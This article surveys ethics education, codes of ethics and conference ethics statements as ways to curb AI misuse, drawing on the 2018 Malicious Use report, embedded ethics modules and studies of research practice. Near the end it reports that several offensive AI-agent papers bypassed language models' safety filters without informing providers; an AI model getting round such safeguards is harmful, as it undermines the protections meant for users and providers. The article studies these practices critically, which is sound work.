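# Ethics Education and a Culture of Responsibility Against AI Misuse

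## What the 2018 report proposed

Ethics education in computing teaches the people who build software and AI systems to recognise the harm their work could do and to act on it. One hope is that teaching researchers better would make AI harder to misuse. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology for harm, in a way its makers did not intend. For example, if a company builds an autonomous drone to deliver parcels, and a buyer loads it with explosives and flies it at a crowd, the buyer has misused the drone. Knowledge and tools are dual-use if they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The drone was dual-use from the start, because a machine that can find an address and set down a package can already do most of what the attacker needs.

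Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used the example of the delivery drone to argue that so many of the tasks worth automating are dual-use that AI researchers may be unable to avoid producing work that someone can turn to harm. The 26 authors came from universities (especially Oxford and Cambridge), the AI company OpenAI, and groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. Their report grew out of a workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which preventive measures looked useful and tractable, and the vote helped to set the report's focus.

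*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* sorted the threats into three domains. In digital security, it predicted that AI would automate attacks that had needed skilled labour, such as spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to one victim. Physical security covered attacks with drones and other machines, including attempts to make driverless cars crash. Political security covered surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. The report considered only technologies that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and it left out unintended harms such as algorithmic bias, which it said had drawn more attention until then. That choice matters for education because a student can learn a great deal about biased algorithms without considering how a criminal might use the code.

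### Where education comes in

The report makes four numbered recommendations, none of which mentions education. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers; researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously; the field should borrow best practices from areas such as computer security; and more kinds of people should join the discussion.

Education comes up a few pages later, among four priority areas for further research. The authors wanted work on lessons from cybersecurity, on how openly researchers should publish, on "promoting a culture of responsibility", and on technological and policy solutions. A culture of responsibility is their name for shared habits and norms that keep AI researchers and their employers mindful of misuse, from training and recruitment through to research and development. The passage on it takes up about a page and consists mostly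 of questions, under four headings:

- **Education.** Which formal and informal methods of teaching scientists and engineers about responsible use work best, and how could they fit into the training of AI researchers?
- **Ethical statements and standards.** What role should these play, and who should implement and enforce them?
- **Whistleblowing measures.** How well has legal protection for insiders who report wrongdoing worked in other fields, and could it help at all against misuse of AI?
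- **Nuanced narratives.** Is there a short, compelling way to talk about AI that avoids both the "robot apocalypse" and the "automation boon"? The authors wondered whether "dual-use" might itself serve.

Citing Brundage and colleagues as having recommended ethics education overstates what they wrote. They did think the subject important: they highlighted education in their summary, and elsewhere they called a strong ethical culture in the AI community "vital". But they left education off their list, towards the end of the report, of what people could act on at once, which covered openness models, lessons from other sciences, dialogue about particular risks and research on defences.

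Recommendation #2 comes closest to placing a demand on individual researchers. It calls on them to let concerns about misuse influence their research priorities and norms, and to reach out to the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. The report's examples include advising policymakers and thinking about the possible applications of different projects before choosing one. The questions about a culture of responsibility concern how a university, an employer or a professional body might bring about this conduct. The report connects the conduct to these questions only in the last paragraph of an appendix, which says that technical and policy people would need to trust one another to develop norms, ethics education, standards and laws together.

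Teaching alone may not get researchers to discuss malicious uses of AI. Workshop participants worried that technical researchers were avoiding the subject because an association with malicious use might tarnish the field, cost it funding or bring on premature regulation. Researchers who keep quiet for those reasons already understand the danger, so a course that teaches them about it does little to address their reasons for silence.

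### What to teach, and how to keep it from becoming a ritual

Appendix B of the report, which expands on the research areas, gives ethics education a fairly narrow purpose: to show AI researchers the risks of malicious applications and prepare them to decide when a technology should be open and how to design it. The report acknowledges that no long-term research existed on how such teaching affects researchers' careers and decisions, so the case for it in 2018 rested on plausibility.

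The 2018 report's questions follow from that gap. One is whether the curriculum should cover methods for working through a hard case, principles to apply, or the theories philosophers argue over. Others are how teachers should revise it as AI and security change, and who should teach it. Philosophers know the arguments, but they may not know which detail of a system an attacker would want. AI researchers know the systems, and the report raises the question of whether the field should build up its own capacity to teach ethics instead of bringing in outsiders.

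The most practical of these questions is how an ethics course could engage with what AI developers already care about. The report notes that students and professionals in other fields sometimes treat ethics training as a burden with no bearing on their actual decisions. One later answer is the embedded ethics module, a short ethics lesson placed inside a technical computing course and tied to its content.

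The appendix also has an entry on "ethics statements and standards", by which Brundage and colleagues meant declarations that companies and research organisations would sign. These differ from the passages on possible harms that some conferences later required in research papers. Their two examples were an initiative of the engineers' association IEEE and the Asilomar AI Principles, developed by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Brundage and colleagues worried about "greenwash", a word for environmental claims that cover up a lack of change, since a company can sign a set of principles and carry on as before. They asked what institutions would ensure that signatories kept their commitments, and suggested that the standards might include provisions on reporting and accountability. They also asked whether such documents were the best way to start an industry-wide conversation.

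A related entry on norms covers the opposite concern, that norms strong enough to bind people can also preserve rigid or biased habits and hamper diversity and creativity in the field. Whistleblowing has no entry in the appendix.

### From a lesson to a prevented attack

The proposals from Brundage and colleagues contain most of the steps by which ethics education might reduce misuse, although the report does not trace how one leads to another. Education could affect what researchers choose to build, what they publish, which safeguards they add and what they report.

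The earliest decision is which project to pursue, and a researcher who has thought about misuse might drop one line of work for another. The effect is limited because most research is dual use, with few projects useful only to attackers, and because a rival may pursue the idea anyway.

Researchers can choose how much of a result to publish. They can describe it in outline, give pseudocode (a plain-language sketch of the program), or release the source code and trained model with a tutorial. Sharing less means others need more skill and computing power to recreate the result. Withholding part of the code is therefore a countermeasure, a concrete step that makes misuse of the research harder. The report gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which criminals could use for fraud and disinformation. Withholding code also slows legitimate research, and it gives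 only partial protection. According to the report, other groups often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks, and determined, well-funded attackers can steal code. The report considered withholding code more promising against less capable attackers, when combined with other measures.

A group can also build safeguards into how it offers a finished system. If a company keeps the model on its own servers and lets users send requests to it, the company can limit the number of requests, prohibit malicious use in its terms and take offenders to court. This protection is also imperfect, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct the model by sending it enough queries and studying the answers.

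Reporting can take several forms, such as telling a company about a security flaw before publishing it, as computer security researchers commonly do. A researcher who foresees a harmful application can warn the people it threatens, and an employee can take a concern outside the firm. Going outside the firm depends on the law as well as on conscience. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary US whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but not those who report dangers that are still legal. California added protections in its AI safety law, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. In October 2026, the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the passage of the federal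 *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

Ethics education has to work indirectly, through the people who build AI systems. It may change what they do, which may change how much skill, money or time an attack takes. It does not change what a malicious user wants. Someone who buys a delivery drone to attack a crowd has probably never taken the manufacturer's ethics training, and the training would probably not have stopped them.

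That chain gives three tests for any measure that promises to reduce misuse through education:

- **Knowledge.** Can people who have taken the course look at a piece of research and explain how someone might misuse it? An examination can settle this.
- **Stated choices.** Do they say they would act differently? Researchers can find out with a questionnaire or a vignette study, an experiment in which people say what they would do in short described situations. What authors write about possible harms in their own papers belongs here as well.
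- **Actual conduct.** Do they abandon a project, hold back code, add a safeguard or make a report, including when it costs them something?

Only conduct affects what an attacker can do, and it is by far the hardest of the three to study. The decisions that matter may come years after the course, inside companies that do not publish them. A fair comparison also needs similar people who did not take the course, since students who choose an ethics elective may already have been more careful. Knowledge is easy to measure but is weak evidence of conduct, because a person can pass the exam, give the right answer on the questionnaire and still release everything when a deadline arrives.

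### The response in the House of Lords

British legislators soon considered how to make researchers think about misuse, and they turned to funding before teaching. In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* (2018). Its passage on criminal misuse does not cite Brundage and colleagues, so it is unclear whether their report influenced the committee's proposal, but the two reports drew on some of the same people. The committee had written evidence from the Future of Humanity Institute, and on a visit to Cambridge its members met researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had helped to organise the Oxford workshop.

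The Cambridge researchers told the committee that their colleagues in AI were often naïve about the possible applications of their research. They suggested that about 1% of AI research on applications with a high risk of misuse should stay unpublished. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, agreed that researchers had a duty to make sure their work did not lend itself to obvious misuse. But he preferred principles and guidelines to definitive rules, and pointed to 3D printing, which can be used for both illegal firearms and medical advances.

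The committee wanted something firmer than guidelines. It recommended that universities and research councils refuse to fund AI research unless the application showed an awareness of how others might misuse the work and set out how the applicants would prevent it. This would have reached every applicant, including those who would never choose an ethics course, and given them a strong reason to think about misuse at least once. But it would have recorded only what applicants said they would do. The committee did not propose that funders check afterwards whether researchers had taken the steps they promised, and application forms lend themselves to the box-ticking that the 2018 report warned about.

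The UK government replied in June 2018 with its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report*. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, agreed with the recommendation but declined to add any new measures. It said that its peer reviewers already assessed ethical issues and that, where appropriate, it used a framework for responsible innovation, the practice of identifying, weighing and reducing a technology's possible harms during its development. It said these existing processes would take concerns about AI into account. The committee had also wanted the Turing Institute and a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise researchers on preventing misuse. The government was still setting up the centre and made no specific commitment on that advice.

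## Ethics modules in computing degrees

In 2017 the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons started Embedded EthiCS at Harvard, a programme that adds ethics modules to ordinary computing courses. The programme was about a year old when Brundage and colleagues raised their questions about ethics teaching. Other universities soon set up similar programmes.

*Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of ethics modules to two Harvard electives on the ethics of computing. Even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it as soon as they had a technical design problem to solve. A separate ethics course does little to change that habit because students take it apart from their design work. The founders expected change to come from repeated modules rather than a single one. Over a degree, the modules would build on one another and teach students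 that ethical reasoning is a normal part of the job.

There were also practical reasons to use modules. Most computing degrees have little room for another full course, and many computer scientists are untrained or unwilling to teach ethics, as Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*.

### How a module works

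At Harvard, a doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy joins a computing course as a teaching assistant. After consulting the professor, the assistant picks an ethical problem that the technical material raises, leads one or two classes on it and sets an assignment. One assistant can cover three or four courses in a term, and the professor typically gives up about three hours. Grosz and colleagues advise professors to attend the session and count the assignment towards the grade, so that students do not treat the module as optional.

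Northeastern University in Boston has run a similar programme since 2019. In autumn 2021 the philosopher Meica Magnani taught the module in an undergraduate course on the foundations of AI, in two 100-minute sessions.

In the first session, students used the Moral Machine, an MIT website where users choose whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. Small groups listed the factors that mattered in each case, and the class debated whether a survey of public intuition is a good guide to how such a car should behave. Magnani then taught them stakeholder analysis, in which a designer lists everyone a system affects, works out what each has at stake and looks for conflicts. The class proposed and criticised technical and policy fixes for those conflicts.

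The second session dealt with bias in automated decisions. Students worked out where bias could enter systems such as facial recognition and predicted whom it would harm. For homework, which took about an hour, each student chose an AI application and described its stakeholders, the possible conflicts between them and the worst that could happen if many people adopted it.

One of the suggested applications was autonomous weapons. A student who chose it would have thought about deliberate harm but not about misuse, because a weapon's makers intend it to do harm. The worst-case question comes closer to addressing misuse, since a student could use it to work out what a burglar might do with somebody's household robot, but the exercise as Kopec and colleagues describe it does not require this.

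### What students reported

Harvard tried out its modules in 14 courses in 2017 and 2018 and surveyed students after the sessions. In every course, more than 80% agreed that the session was interesting, and in all but two, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computing courses. These answers measure enjoyment, and they probably leave out students who did not attend.

Low attendance can be a large problem. *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* (Lattman, 2023), an article in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, describes a lecture that about 50 of the nearly 200 students on the course attended. The lecturer spent 20 minutes on the meaning of "responsible" and later asked what software engineers should do if they can foresee that a design choice will cause harm. Lattman answered in a short essay that they should not make that choice, but left not knowing how to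 foresee harm or what to do if a manager insisted on the harmful choice.

Naomi Bashkansky, a student involved in the Harvard AI Safety Team, told Lattman that students often know the right answer before class. Alexander Pedersen found his first module very good but the later ones "funny-bad". He thought the philosophers had gaps in their technical knowledge and called the programme "almost just performative". Two other students had enjoyed their lectures. Simmons replied that feedback had been extremely positive and that she expected repeated modules to have an effect. She said success would take time to measure because the real test was students' later work in industry.

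The complaint about easy answers matters for misuse because almost any student knows that it is wrong to help a fraudster. It is harder to spot which part of a system would help a fraudster, and to hold that part back when colleagues want to publish.

The University of Toronto started its own programme in 2020, and its *Publications and Presentations* page lists three evaluations, each with the computer scientist Diane Horton as first author. For the first, published in 2022, Horton and colleagues added two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing to an introductory course for computing majors. Students argued the case of an assigned party, such as a health professional or someone who put privacy first. Before and after the modules, they answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence that they could handle such issues (self-efficacy). As a comparison,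 students in a different introductory course without the modules answered the same questions.

Among the 217 students who had the modules, the average confidence score rose from 28.14 to 32.39 out of 42, according to Somerset's *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*. That is about 0.7 of a point per question on a seven-point scale. The average for the 624 other students barely changed, from 27.87 to 28.21, so the passing of a term cannot easily explain the first group's gain. But Horton and colleagues did not assign students at random, and the groups differed, with women making up 24% of those who had the modules and 38% of the rest. Students can also feel readier to raise an ethical problem without being any better at noticing one.

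In 2023 Horton and colleagues studied whether taking more modules brings more benefit. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), the first module reliably raised scores, but further modules in the same semester added nothing. Scores then fell between semesters, and a new module brought them back to the earlier level. The founders of Harvard's program had hoped that modules would build on one another, but in Toronto later modules seem to have restored a fading effect.

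The third evaluation, in 2024, followed students into work placements. Horton and colleagues examined whether the students had learned more about ethics on their own, recognised ethical issues at work and thought the modules had helped. The results suggested that modules can have an effect beyond the classroom, though Horton and colleagues wanted more research. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, on its page about the programme, *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, quotes a student who paid for accessibility features with their own money during an internship, and another who handled personal data more carefully. Both are examples of conduct, but the institute helps to run the programme and chose the quotations, and students cannot report problems they overlooked.

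At Northeastern, Kopec and colleagues measured students' moral attitudes before and after the ethics modules. They had found that many students see a technology as a mere tool and hold only its user responsible for any harm. A student who believes this has little reason to think about misuse. In autumn 2021, the researchers asked students in five courses to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of the 416 students enrolled, 189 gave usable answers both times.

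Agreement that value judgements run through the design process rose from 3.87 to 4.21. Agreement that any legal design choice is morally permissible fell from 1.80 to 1.61. Agreement rose only slightly on the other two statements, from 4.57 to 4.65 on the importance of considering the moral implications of each choice and from 4.54 to 4.61 on the need to work with experts from other disciplines. Many students had already given these two statements the top mark, so those scores had little room to rise.

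The study had no control group. As a check, Kopec and colleagues asked students whether they had been sure of their choice of degree before they enrolled, which the modules should not have affected. Agreement rose from 3.63 to 3.71, the same increase as for the statement on moral implications, so only the first two changes can be distinguished from noise. Afterwards, students also agreed that the module had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13) and more motivated to address them (4.03), but not that it had improved their programming (2.58). They were evidently not agreeing with everything, though they may still have overrated benefits that they knew their teachers hoped for.

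### Little about misuse

Most of this teaching concerns harm that nobody intends. Harvard, Northeastern and Toronto describe 14 modules in these papers and on their websites. Five concern privacy or personal data, and four concern bias or fairness at least in part. The others cover fake news, addictive games, recommendation systems, design for disabled users and ethical specifications for software. The fake news module comes closest to covering misuse, since people often spread false stories on purpose. But students considered whether Facebook had a duty to suppress those stories, and did not have to protect a system of their own.

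The list of 14 is incomplete. Northeastern also ran a module in a cybersecurity course, and one Toronto student recalled a lesson about an exploited security flaw. Computer security courses are a natural place to teach about misuse because their students already study attackers. In *Principles Matter*, Petelka, Finn and colleagues (2022) describe adding ethics teaching to a security course. They found many benefits, but concluded that a single course cannot give students all the support they need to resolve ethical dilemmas.

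Standalone ethics courses have a similar gap. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a paper on role-playing exercises, lists their usual topics as law, privacy, inequality, justice, human rights, fairness and transparency. According to Abdalla and colleagues, a 2020 analysis of ethics syllabi by Casey Fiesler and colleagues found that just over half covered privacy and surveillance and none covered military applications.

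Curriculum guidelines now give ethics more room. The professional bodies ACM and IEEE Computer Society and the AI association AAAI issue recommendations for computer science degrees about once a decade. The *Executive Summary* (2024) of the latest version, CS2023, describes ethics as an integral part of most subject areas. *Body of Knowledge*, the table of recommended teaching time, lists 18 core hours for "Society, Ethics, and the Profession", 12 for AI and 6 for security. Each of the other 16 subject areas also has its own ethics unit, according to *Strategies for Operationalizing the CS2023 Society-Ethics-Profession Recommendations* (2024).

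The core ethics topics in ACM's *SEP CS Core* include computer crime, fraud, malware and ways to report designs that may break the law or a professional code. Graduates whose degrees follow the guidelines should therefore know how criminals use computers. But the list has no topic on how someone might misuse a graduate's own research, or on how much of that research to publish.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

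Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States. Those who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism were more confident that they could deal with ethical issues and that workplaces would respond to concerns. They also leaned more towards techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve any problem. This could hinder efforts to prevent misuse, since people who hold that belief may put too much trust in safeguards that attackers can get round.

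Among 132 survey respondents who had come across an ethical concern at work, the more confident were somewhat more likely to say that they had acted on it, for example by telling a manager or refusing to work on the project. Self-efficacy may therefore affect what students go on to do, as well as how they feel. But Padiyath and colleagues caution that people may instead have gained confidence because they acted. The survey also cannot show that the courses caused any of these differences, and it did not cover embedded modules.

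Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their search for a first job. Nearly all came from universities with compulsory ethics teaching. Respondents ranked pay first among six listed considerations and ethical concerns last. Some had applied to a company with a record of a practice they said worried them, such as invading people's privacy. When the researchers showed them examples of what the company had done, only 55% said this made them less likely to apply. Students commonly argued that somebody else would take the job anyway, and the same argument could be used to excuse publishing a dangerous tool.

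The survey shows that people can receive some ethics teaching and still put ethics last. Because almost all respondents had received such teaching, the survey cannot show how they would have chosen without it.

More encouragingly, it also found that final-year students and recent graduates underestimated how many of their peers had ethical concerns. Thirty percent were concerned about military use of their work, but respondents guessed that only 17% of their field felt the same. Similarly, 22% were strongly concerned about invasions of privacy, but respondents guessed 1%. A class discussion could easily correct such mistakes. People who think they are alone with a worry have less reason to voice it, and a culture of responsibility depends on people voicing their worries.

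It is still largely unknown whether ethics modules make graduates reason better about the systems they build. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) argues for bringing these modules into theoretical computer science. It describes the claim that they improve reasoning as the deepest claim of the embedded ethics movement, but adds that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has tested it for theory courses.

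### Evidence on conduct from other fields

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) examined what students did after an ethics class. They divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups, one studying the ethics of eating meat and the other the ethics of giving to charity. Each group had one article to read, an optional video and a 50-minute discussion. The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

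Eric Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect, partly because earlier research had found that ethics professors behave no better than their colleagues. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, which may have swayed the students. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer therefore ran a second study using assistants with varied diets, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). The share fell from 51% to 42%, although the receipts covered only 113 of the students taught. The effect may not last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues found a smaller drop after a class at Occidental College on the climate and health effects of meat, and it had roughly disappeared by the end of the academic year.

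Deciding whether to release research is much harder than choosing lunch. Students choose lunch every day, can usually tell which dishes contain meat, and lose little by ordering something else. An AI researcher may not see how a criminal could use a program, and may give up recognition by withholding it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that people apply lessons in life more readily when the connection is obvious. Teaching about misuse should therefore include practice at the actual decision, such as how much of a voice-imitation program to publish, and should come shortly before researchers have to make it.

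The Riverside students also read an article that argued for one conclusion, and most philosophers who write on the subject agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is better. Toronto's teachers instead follow the principle "Don't proselytize" and let students make up their own minds. That approach suits a university, but students who reach opposite views about publishing code will not all become more careful.

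Investment advisers provide evidence from working life. In 2010 the share of questions on rules and ethics in a US qualification exam was cut in favour of technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who had passed the old version with colleagues at the same employer, in the same place and year, who had passed the new one. Those who had passed the old version were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct and more likely to leave employers that were going through scandals. The research covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019).

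Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that the exam affected what advisers regarded as acceptable, not just which rules they knew. This is the best reason to think ethics teaching could change how AI developers behave, because the evidence concerns what professionals did at work. But advisers take the exam to qualify and have a duty to put their clients' interests first, whereas AI researchers need no licence and often break no rule by publishing dual-use code. AI researchers also have to imagine both the victim and the attacker in advance, while an adviser who cheats a client knows who the victim is.

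## Codes of ethics and ethics statements

Computing has written rules of conduct, although nobody can bar a software developer from the trade the way a regulator can bar a dishonest investment adviser. The ACM, the largest computing society, adopted a new code of ethics on 22 June 2018, the first revision since 1992. Four months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had asked what part ethical standards could play against misuse.

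### What the ACM code requires

The ACM (2018) code deals with misuse more directly than most ethics modules. Under the code, members should secure their systems against "accidental and intentional misuse", and where misuse is predictable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". They should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should keep reassessing it or not deploy it. Members who notice signs that a system could cause harm must report them, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing.

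The rule on predictable misuse is hard to apply to research. Most AI work is dual use, so researchers can nearly always predict some misuse, and a literal reading would rule out much of the field. A fictional case study in the ACM's booklet is more practical. Quinn, a medical researcher, has built a tool that links anonymous genetic, clinical and social media records, and suggests releasing the source code so that others can look for bugs. The ACM warns that a public release could let people identify the patients. It advises the team to consult its ethics board first and to consider sharing the code only on request, under restricted terms. That would be the kind of countermeasure the 2018 report described.

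The ACM enforces the code through complaints against members. A complainant normally has 180 days from the alleged violation to file, and the chair of the ethics committee decides whether to pursue the case. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to a ban on publishing with the ACM or expulsion. The time limit is poorly suited to misuse because a criminal may start using a tool years after its release, although the chair can accept late complaints. The ACM also keeps most of the process confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has ever punished anyone for ignoring a risk of misuse. It cannot discipline developers who are not members, and a member it expels can still write software.

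### An experiment with the code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the new code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professionals in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

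All participants then worked through 11 vignettes, most of them based on questions programmers had posted online. For each, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. According to web logs, all but two students in the code group had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page. Excluding those two did not change the result.

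One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company had programmed diesel cars to detect an official inspection and to pollute less while it lasted. Participants said whether they would write software of this kind:

| Group | Would write it | Unsure | Would not write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the code | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| Students who did not | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals who saw the code | 21 | 1 | 27 |
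| Professionals who did not | 21 | 3 | 32 |

(The published results label the answers only A and B. A must mean writing the software, because 19 students who recalled the scandal all declined to write it, and only 16 students gave an answer other than B.)

Among students, 17% of those who saw the code would write the software, compared with 21% of those who did not. Among professionals, the small difference was reversed, with 43% of those who saw the code willing to write it and 38% of those who did not. Overall, professionals were about twice as likely as students to be willing, even though 100 of the 105 professionals had said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

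The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would have missed a difference of 15 percentage points more than half the time. The comparison group had also read that their employer valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal. Spending a few minutes with a code is also much weaker training than studying for a qualification exam, which seems to have improved the conduct of investment advisers. Research in other fields is more favourable to codes. Six of the eight earlier studies of simulated decisions that McNamara and colleagues cite found fewer unethical choices when a code was present.

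The vignettes dealt with the developer's own behaviour, such as collecting user data or being honest with a customer, and none tested whether developers would guard against misuse of AI by outsiders. Even the emissions software is not an example of misuse, because its makers intend it to cheat. McNamara and colleagues mention one study that comes closer. In 1996, Susan Harrington found that codes did little to deter employees from computer abuse, such as writing viruses or breaking into systems, and that a tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. That tendency resembles the view of the Northeastern students who held only the user of a technology responsible for any harm.

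The researchers asked afterwards whether anyone had recognised a news story, and 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 would write the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 students would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers how their decisions resemble notorious cases may help.

This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow such news may already be more conscientious, and anyone who recognises the story also knows which answer looks bad. To test whether the knowledge itself matters, researchers would have to teach the case to a random half of a class and compare the two halves. They could not check for the same pattern among the professionals, because only one of them mentioned the scandal.

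### Statements in research papers

A developer may read a code of ethics years before it matters, whereas a conference can ask researchers about misuse just as they are about to publish, and can reject their paper. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began to require each paper to include a broader impact statement on the ethical aspects and possible social consequences of the work. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist.

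NeurIPS still requires the checklist and rejects papers without it before review. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors do not need a separate section on broader impacts, but they should still consider possible harms. One checklist question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models and image generators. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify their answer. NeurIPS suggests usage rules, restricted access or safety filters, but notes that many papers need no safeguards and asks only for a good-faith effort.

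An answer can be very short. *Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation* (2026) answers "N/A" and adds one sentence stating that the work releases no high-risk models or datasets. That may well be right, but a reader cannot tell how carefully anyone considered it. *ThermoRL* (2025), a preprint on making proteins withstand heat, answers "Yes" but has the placeholder "TODO" where the justification should be. This shows that authors can choose an answer before writing a justification, though a preprint is not evidence of what NeurIPS accepts.

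NeurIPS also has a code of ethics, which bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Under the code, authors should consider whether someone could misuse their work to injure people, commit fraud or impersonate public figures, and models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards. But the code also says that every paper should contain enough information for others to reproduce the results, which gives authors a reason to publish more detail.

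Reviewers can flag a paper that may violate the code, which sends it to volunteer ethics reviewers. In 2026, NeurIPS asked each volunteer to take up to five papers, with a main review period of two weeks. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but cannot reject it. The programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality, and NeurIPS can also revoke a publication later. These powers are stronger than those the ACM has over most developers, but they depend on a reviewer noticing the problem. Papers are not normally rejected because their authors answered "no" to a checklist question, which encourages honesty but also means that a paper can be accepted with no safeguards.

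### Whether the statements lead to countermeasures

Research on offensive AI agents is a good test of ethics statements because the danger is obvious. These agents use a language model to break into computer systems with little human help. Researchers build them to test defences, but criminals could use the same programs to attack victims. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers that introduced such agents between 2023 and 2026. Of these, 57% recognised the dual-use problem, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, which meant restricting access to the code for security reasons, reporting a flaw to the company concerned or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

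The researchers described precautions for the experiment in 91% of the papers, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. These precautions protect the laboratory but don't stop anyone else from using the agent. For half the papers, the researchers released source code or attack prompts. In nine papers, they deliberately bypassed a language model's safety filters, and in none of the nine did they mention telling the model's provider how they had done it.

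Awareness of dual use did not clearly lead to action. Of the 31 papers that recognised it, seven reported a concrete countermeasure, compared with one of the other 23. With so few papers, that difference could be due to chance. Papers that released code or prompts were more likely to mention dual use than the others (70% against 44%). Some authors may have discussed the danger because they had already decided to release this material.

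Happe and Cito could count only what the papers reported, and authors may have done more. In 43% of cases, the paper gave no information about code availability, and some of those authors may have withheld the code on purpose. The share of papers with some countermeasure rises to 70% on the most generous assumptions, which include giving credit for general security advice.

Most of these papers predate the ethics rules that six leading security conferences set for 2026. All six may reject papers that do not comply, but only USENIX Security and IEEE S&P require a titled ethics section in every paper. USENIX Security also requires authors to list either their mitigations or the risks they left unmitigated. None of the six requires every paper to discuss misuse. Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing who might suffer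 harm. They want conferences to ask which concrete steps prevent the harm and how much of it the authors accept.

Papers on the security of language models have a similar weakness. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 41. Misuse came up in 37%, and most authors treated it as an afterthought if they considered it at all. No paper stated that its authors had warned a model's developer about a weakness before publishing, partly because many of the researchers attacked older models or ones they had trained themselves.

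A checklist can also contain the wrong questions. Lent and colleagues discuss one that includes questions about whether anyone could use the work for military purposes or to oppress or manipulate people. The answer is usually yes for research on attacks, so these questions do little to distinguish a dangerous paper from a harmless one.

Security researchers also disagree about whether withholding code is the responsible choice. Lent and colleagues criticise the 36% of papers that came without usable code, because defenders then have to rebuild an attack before they can prepare for it, and criminals may use the delay. Happe and Cito count restricted access as a countermeasure. If a conference asks for "responsible release" without saying whether that means publishing or withholding code, authors can defend either choice.

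### The protein designers' pledge

Researchers can also set standards for their own field. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety. The organisers modelled it on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up guidelines for recombinant DNA. The summit led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), a pledge for scientists who develop AI protein-design tools. These tools could speed up work on vaccines and medicines, but someone might also use them to design a harmful protein.

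Signatories make ten voluntary commitments. They promise not to conduct research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse, to keep evaluating their software for security risks, and to report concerning research practices. If they cannot resolve a serious risk, they can limit the software's release. The most specific promise is to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for hazardous sequences. A protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so a company that screens DNA orders has a chance to stop an attack.

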